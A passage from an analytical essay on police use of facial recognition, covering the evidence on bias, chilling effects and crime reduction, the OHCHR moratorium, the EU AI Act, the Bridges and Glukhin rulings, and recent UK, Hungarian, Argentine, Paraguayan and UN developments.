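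In *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, the UK government replied that the police were confident their training and procedures protected the public from this bias. It also asked the inspectorate to check. The inspectors found that some investigators misunderstood what a match meant, which undermines that confidence. They also reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

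The evidence on live systems is more favourable, though less conclusive than the Met suggests. The laboratory found the Met's system accurate and balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses, which are at least 0.6 and typically 0.64. But eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The Met said the sample was very small and any imbalance was not statistically significant.

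Whether that is right depends partly on who walked past the cameras. If half of them were Black and everyone was equally likely to trigger a false alert, eight or more of ten false alerts would be for Black people about 5% of the time by chance. If a third were Black, this would happen about 0.3% of the time. The watchlist matters too, because a false match requires someone on it who looks similar. A force with many young Black men on its list will probably stop more innocent young Black men, even if its software treats every face alike.

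A low error count can reveal little about bias. Essex Police had one wrong alert in 383,356 match attempts, and one error is too few to show which groups the software fails. The force later paused its live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the UK data protection regulator, the ICO. A count of false alerts also can't show whether a system is biased in finding wanted people from one group more reliably than those from another.

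Officers can discriminate in choosing whom to scan, even if the software is unbiased. South Wales Police let officers photograph a person with a phone and search for a match. In 2025 people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned, compared with about 7% of the area's population and 11% of those arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). A perfect algorithm would not have changed these proportions, because officers chose whom to scan. They scanned only 271 people this way, including 14 children, two of them under ten.

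### Fear and anonymity

Researchers can't count the people who stay away from protests, as Hicks pointed out, but they can ask people about surveillance. OHCHR's 2022 report cited three surveys (paragraph 47). In one from 2015, 25% of participants who knew about Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked details of US mass surveillance, had changed how they used some technology. In another, between 34% and 61% of writers, depending on the country, had avoided or considered avoiding certain topics for fear of government surveillance. The Norwegian Board of Technology found that 39% of respondents would avoid words and phrases that the police monitor.

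These surveys are mostly about communication, and avoiding a word is much easier than staying away from a march. They also rely on self-reports, and the figure for writers includes people who considered avoiding a topic but wrote about it anyway. The surveys make it plausible that facial recognition has a chilling effect, but they don't show how large it is. Comparing turnout among people who knew about the cameras at a march with turnout among similar people who didn't would provide much better evidence.

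In a survey by the London mayor's policing office, 85% of respondents supported using live facial recognition to find serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and those at risk of harming themselves, the BBC reported. But many of them might still avoid a protest where police were scanning faces. Even if only a small minority is afraid, it could well include many people with a grievance against the police, who have the most reason to protest.

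The case for a ban has some basis besides fear. Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* reports that the state's privacy watchdog warned of "collective privacy" harm during the trial. The police said they pixelated and immediately deleted images of people who were not on the list, and the Met deletes such people's biometric data at once. If they do this reliably, they can't use the data to reconstruct a passer-by's movements later. That is a serious answer to the worry about tracking, but people walking past a camera have to trust that the deletion happens.

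Much of the disagreement is about how much a deleted scan matters. The police treat it as almost harmless, since nobody looks at the result and nothing remains. OHCHR held that processing a face without consent interferes with privacy in itself, and Big Brother Watch objects that police are treating millions of innocent people like suspects. The failed trial at London's stations scanned 330,000 people and caught nobody. By the police's reasoning it did the public very little harm, but by OHCHR's it interfered with the privacy of everyone scanned.

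### Does it reduce crime?

In paragraph 51 of the 2022 report, OHCHR called the effectiveness of surveillance "often doubtful". Most of the studies it cited found that cameras reduced offences such as car theft modestly at most, and they generally found no effect on violent crime. A comparison of cities found little or no correlation between the number of cameras and the amount of crime. The office also criticised gunshot detectors and crime-prediction software. None of this evidence was about facial recognition, and ordinary cameras work mainly by deterring people or recording what they do. Live facial recognition helps police find people they are already looking for, and it could do that well even if it deterred no one.

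Live facial recognition does help police find some of the people they are looking for. The Met made 962 arrests following live deployments in the year to September 2025. More than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls, including suspected rape and strangulation. The Met made about one arrest for every 3,100 faces scanned, while Western Australia Police made 122 arrests, or one for every 11,300 faces. Officers would have caught some of these people anyway, so the arrest figures overstate the benefit, but it is hard to believe they would have caught all of them as quickly.

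Only some of these results fit the serious-crime limit in OHCHR's 2022 report. Half of the alerts in Western Australia led officers to registered sex offenders, whom they "engaged with". Checking on a registered offender may be useful, but it does not obviously count as investigating or preventing a serious crime. The Met's system raises the same problem, since Big Brother Watch complains that most of the people it flagged were not wanted for arrest.

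There is less evidence that facial recognition reduces crime. Between October 2025 and March 2026 the Met tested fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. Officers made 173 arrests in 24 operations, and crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Without a comparison with similar areas, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. Crime might have fallen anyway or moved elsewhere. The Met announced these results without releasing its full evaluation, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*.

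### Ban, moratorium or regulated use?

Bachelet's case for a moratorium was strongest on accuracy, which is also where the technology has since improved most. In 2021 she told a Council of Europe hearing that authorities urgently needed to address accuracy and discriminatory impacts, according to Biometric Update's *UN rights report calls for moratorium on remote biometrics in public*. Because software has improved, the objection that most live alerts are wrong largely no longer applies, at least where police set a high match threshold and the people they want are in the crowd. Engineers can also narrow the gaps in accuracy between groups. But officers can still scan minorities more often or mistake a match for proof, and accurate software takes away more anonymity than error-prone software did.

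Her conditions also included privacy law, due diligence and independent oversight, and the case for a moratorium now rests mainly on these. The UK started using the technology before putting all of these safeguards in place. Thirteen of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition by March 2026, according to POST. Eight months later, in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office announced plans to create a statutory framework and a new independent oversight body. Bachelet wanted governments to have both before they used the technology. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) complained that the police had started using the database search without adequate safeguards.

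Waiting would have left some of the people the Met arrested free for longer, and a police force can't learn everything from a laboratory, especially how its officers will treat a match. But laboratories can test accuracy and bias without scanning the public, and governments can pass laws and set up regulators before the police use the technology. Bachelet's conditional demand was reasonable for ordinary streets and stations, and the British experience supports it.

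A ban makes it harder than a conditional moratorium does for a future government to misuse biometric surveillance, because the system is not already in place. OHCHR came close to recognising this advantage in paragraph 55 of the 2022 report, where it warned that authorities can easily repurpose surveillance infrastructure, including after a change in politics. Once a government has met the moratorium's conditions and installed the cameras, its successor can replace a list of fugitives with a list of union organisers. A future government could repeal a ban too, but it would then have to buy and install the system, which would give people more time to notice and object.

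This danger is greatest at protests, where a conditional moratorium was too weak. Police who miss a wanted robber at a march can look for him the next day, but a civil servant who stays at home because of the cameras has lost her chance to take part. The office's separate instruction never to identify peaceful participants was the better rule for protests, and Bachelet should have made it her main demand.

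## What have governments, courts and UN bodies done since?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the binding law closest to Bachelet's 2021 recommendations. Article 5, which lists the banned practices, has applied since 2 February 2025. There is little reason to credit her with the Act, because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, five months before her report. That draft already banned social scoring by public authorities and restricted live biometric identification by police. Her report seems to have borrowed from the draft on social scoring.

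| Practice | OHCHR in 2021 | AI Act, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Ban on scoring by governments | Ban for governments and companies, if the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |
| Emotion recognition | Warning about use by public authorities | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting people by group | Ban on sorting on any prohibited discriminatory ground | Ban on using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exemption that mentions law enforcement |
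| Live remote identification in public | Moratorium | Ban on police use, with three exceptions |

EU lawmakers defined social scoring, which OHCHR did not. Under their definition, a city may keep a record of unpaid parking fines but may not use it to refuse a child a school place.

The Act stops employers and schools from using emotion recognition, whereas OHCHR was worried about its use by the police. The Act classes police lie detectors and similar tools as "high-risk" systems, which are legal if they meet certain requirements.

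The exemption for sorting people is badly drafted. It covers the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". A broad reading could let police run something like the "Uyghur alarm". The Act's preamble gives sorting images by hair or eye colour as an example, which favours a narrower reading.

### Live and retrospective identification in the EU

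Police in the EU may use live remote identification in public only where strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in one of sixteen kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

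A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, or within 24 hours in an emergency. The police must also first assess the effect on fundamental rights, and they may look only for the individuals they are targeting. A country has to pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions, and without such a law the ban is complete.

This is stricter than Bachelet's moratorium in some ways. OHCHR had asked states only to consider independent authorisation in advance, and it did not limit use to serious crime until 2022. But the Act has no special rule for protests. If a murder suspect may be at a march, police with a judge's approval can scan everyone there, which OHCHR's 2020 rule against untargeted surveillance of assemblies would forbid. The Act also exempts national security, and it doesn't stop European companies from exporting systems that European police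 could not use.

Article 26 regulates retrospective matching by police, which Article 5 does not ban. Police searching stored footage for a suspect or a convicted person would need approval from a judge or another authority within 48 hours, except when first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They could not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of one or a missing person. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the obligations for such high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. For now, the EU regulates these searches mainly through older data protection law. OHCHR warned in 2022 that searching footage afterwards can be as intrusive as live identification.

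### Bridges and Glukhin

On 11 August 2020, seven weeks after OHCHR published its report on protests, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had twice been near the force's live facial recognition cameras in Cardiff, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018.

The court found for him on three points. Officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras, so the interference with his privacy lacked an adequate legal basis. The force's data protection impact assessment was defective. The force had also not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as equality law required.

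The judges asked for safeguards but did not bar the technology. They also rejected Bridges's argument that scanning him was disproportionate. They held that the effect on him was negligible and that scanning many other people too did not give it more weight. OHCHR's case rests on the opposite view, that processing every face in a crowd is worse than a series of negligible intrusions. Biometric Update's *UN privacy rapporteur criticizes accuracy and proportionality of Wales police use* reports that Joseph Cannataci, then the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, had criticised the same force on proportionality. A court hearing one man's claim has some reason to consider only the effect on him, but a government deciding whether to allow the cameras at all does not.

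The European Court of Human Rights went much further in *Glukhin v Russia*, decided on 4 July 2023. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of this on the messaging service Telegram, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration involving a "quickly assembled" object.

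Russia kept no record that Glukhin could have used to prove the police had used facial recognition. The Strasbourg court inferred that they had, partly because the government offered no other explanation for how they found him so quickly. It held that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The court reasoned that nobody had been in danger and his offence was minor, so neither the matching of the online pictures nor the live search for him in the metro met a pressing social need. It found that using such intrusive technology against him was "incompatible with the ideals and values of a democratic society".

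The court said that states need detailed rules and strong safeguards for facial recognition, but better rules would not have made this use acceptable. The judgment is therefore much closer to OHCHR's "never" than to its moratorium. It does not settle what police may do at a protest when looking for someone violent. Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights by the time of the ruling and had little reason to obey it, but the precedent matters for the 46 remaining states, including the United Kingdom and Hungary.

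### The United Kingdom

South Wales Police lost its court case over live facial recognition because officers had too much discretion, while the Metropolitan Police won in April 2026 because it had written down more of its rules. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, explains that this victory was narrow. The claimants were Shaun Thompson, whom the system had misidentified as his brother, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who avoids protests where police are using the technology. Both sides accepted that the policy interfered with rights to privacy, expression and assembly. They disagreed over whether it was clear enough for people to foresee who might be on a watchlist and where the cameras might be.

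The court thought it was. For crime hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons and selects those whose crime rates are in the top 25% of the local command's area. This rule is clear, but it could make about a quarter of the city eligible, and hotspots are only one of three situations in which the policy allows cameras. The claimants did not ask the court to decide whether the scanning was necessary, and the judges declined to consider permanent cameras. Thompson has said he intends to appeal. For now, the ruling settles only legality, the first part of OHCHR's three-part test.

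A month later the Met used live facial recognition at a protest for the first time, at the Unite the Kingdom march organised by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. South Wales Police had used it on a protest at the Cardiff arms fair eight years earlier, although Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) called the Met's use the technology's first at a protest.

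The Met said it had put the cameras at approach points, not on the route, but people walking to a march have to pass the approach points, so this is a weak defence. It also said it had intelligence that someone attending might threaten public safety. That is a better defence, because OHCHR allowed targeted surveillance on reasonable suspicion about a particular individual. But if the police knew whom they feared, they could have searched for that person alone, and the Met's watchlists usually contain about 17,000 people. Last year's march had also ended in violence, and Biometric Update's *UK watchdog warns of legal risks as London police deploy LFR* reports that police were still looking for more than 50 suspects from it. Searching for them might fit the exception for serious crime, depending on what they had done, but it would still mean scanning thousands of people who had done nothing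 wrong.

The UK comes closer to meeting the condition on openness than the other four conditions for ending Bachelet's moratorium. The Met publishes its policy and puts up signs, and the Home Office held a ten-week public consultation, although police had already been using the technology for years. The country has a general data protection law, but the rules for facial recognition are scattered across that law, human rights law and the common law. Due diligence is uneven, as the late discovery of possible bias in Essex showed. Oversight is incomplete, because police officers authorise their own deployments and several watchdogs share the work of checking them. There is little public sign that police require their suppliers to do their own due diligence, and this lack of evidence counts against the police because the moratorium put the burden of proof on the authorities.

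The planned law could fill some of these gaps. The Home Office wants the new oversight body to be able to monitor compliance and enforce standards, and it wants the framework to give police specific powers and obligations. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the Police Reform Bill would apply to policing and some safeguarding work in England and Wales, while businesses would get a separate code. William Webster, the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, supports the plan but says lawmakers must define the safeguards.

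The government isn't proposing to wait for them. One stated aim of the framework is "supporting adoption of emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies", and more police forces are preparing to start. In August 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation and seven British groups asked Nottinghamshire Police to halt its proposed roll-out (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live*).

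### Hungary, Argentina and Paraguay

Hungary did almost exactly what OHCHR had asked states never to do. In March 2025 Viktor Orbán's government rushed a law through parliament in about a day. It banned assemblies that break the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to children, which in practice meant Pride marches. It also let police use facial recognition to identify attendees, who could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The government also extended the use of facial recognition from crimes to petty offences in general.

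The Hungarian system compares stored images with a state database, so the police could argue that it isn't live and that Article 5 of the AI Act doesn't apply. Civil liberties groups replied that the matching can be fast enough to count as "real-time", which under the Act includes short delays. The Hungarian law is harder to reconcile with *Glukhin* than with the AI Act. In that case, police also used facial recognition on a peaceful demonstrator over a minor, non-criminal offence, and the court ruled that no pressing need justified it.

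Hungary has the data protection law and the regulator that EU membership requires, so on paper it partly meets the conditions on privacy law and oversight. The government held no serious public consultation and did not show that it or its suppliers had carried out due diligence. The conditions matter little here, because a more accurate and better supervised system would only have identified more marchers. More than 100,000 people joined Budapest Pride in June 2025 despite the ban, and the police later said they would not fine participants. The turnout doesn't disprove a chilling effect, because many came to defy the law and nobody knows who stayed away. Orbán lost the April 2026 election, which left the law's future to his opponents.

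Facial recognition has expanded rapidly in Argentina, but a court has also halted its use in Buenos Aires. In 2022 a judge there ruled that the city's live system for finding fugitives was unconstitutional, after evidence that officials had requested biometric data on far more people than were on the fugitive list. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2023 and ruled that the system could restart only with working oversight and checks for discrimination. This amounted to a moratorium, although it covered only one city's system.

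The national government under Javier Milei has instead expanded surveillance, according to an Amnesty International press release carried by piensaChile's *Argentina* (2026). Amnesty said the government had spent at least $1.2 million on surveillance technology, including facial recognition, in 2024 and 2025, and had widened its powers through decrees and resolutions. Amnesty interviewed 21 people, among them journalists, activists and pensioners, and concluded that the surveillance deters protest. The interviews can show that some people are afraid, but 21 are too few to show how common that fear is, and they can't separate the effect of cameras from that of social media monitoring and drones.

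Argentina has had a data protection law since 2000, which partly meets one condition. Expansion by decree falls well short of the consultation OHCHR wanted, and the government has not shown that it meets the other three conditions. Amnesty wants Argentina to go beyond a moratorium and ban the development, sale and use of remote biometric recognition for mass surveillance and for discriminatory targeted surveillance, according to bianet's *Yapay zekâ destekli gözetimin denetimsiz yaygınlaştırılması, otoriter altyapıyı güçlendiriyor* (2026).

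Gullo and Alimonti (2026), in *EFF, TEDIC and CEJIL Challenge Secrecy in the Use of Face Recognition*, report that the three organisations have complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights that Paraguay is withholding basic facts about its use of facial recognition. Paraguay passed a general data protection law in 2025, which goes some way towards meeting one of Bachelet's conditions. The country clearly fails her condition on openness, so outsiders cannot check its due diligence or oversight.

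### The UN after Bachelet

The UN Human Rights Council's *Resolution 54/21 on the Right to privacy in the digital age* (2023) acknowledges that some new technologies may not be compatible with human rights law, and raises concerns about the proportionality of remote biometric surveillance, including facial recognition. This language is stronger than member states had used before, but it is not a moratorium. Columbia University's online annotation of the resolution adds that governments "are called to prohibit" remote biometric identification in public. This looks like a campaigners' demand that ended up in the summary, because the same passage includes a complaint that the resolution's sponsors neglected social media monitoring.

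Volker Türk, who succeeded Bachelet in October 2022, has continued to warn about facial recognition. Biometric Update reported his 2023 remarks under the headline *UN High Commissioner says facial recognition could lead to destruction of privacy*. The firmest text from his term is a 2024 UN toolkit for police, which his office helped produce. Under the toolkit, police must not use facial recognition to identify or track peaceful protesters, or use biometric technology to categorise or profile people during protests, according to Biometric Update's *UN says law enforcement should not use biometrics to surveil protestors*. This repeats the permanent rule from 2020 and extends it to tracking and profiling.

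Türk's June 2026 report on digital technologies makes human rights due diligence the foundation of states' duties over the whole life of an AI system, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)*. In 2020, by contrast, due diligence was one of five conditions a state had to meet before it could resume using facial recognition. Under the 2026 approach, a government could more easily present due diligence as something to do while the technology is in use.

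Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, gave the sharper warning that month. He was not speaking for Türk's office. His position paper, *Facial Recognition Technology*, covers human rights in policing, counter-terrorism and national security. Nexa (2026), an internet research centre in Turin, dates the paper 19 June 2026.

Saul complains that most countries have no act of parliament that expressly authorises facial recognition, limits it and provides for independent oversight. According to *El rostro no es un dato cualquiera* (2026), an article on the Spanish site Radiocable, he wants such a law for every use and absolute bans on some. He would let police identify participants in legitimate protests only in exceptional cases of serious violence and with a judge's prior approval.

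On protests, this is stricter than Bachelet's position, because her office had allowed a similar exception for serious crime without requiring a judge's approval. Elsewhere, Saul proposes permanent limits, whereas Bachelet proposed a pause. His predecessor, Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, had stayed closer to the office's position. In her 2023 report to the UN Human Rights Council, she called for a moratorium on transfers of surveillance technology, which she said was in line with the High Commissioner.
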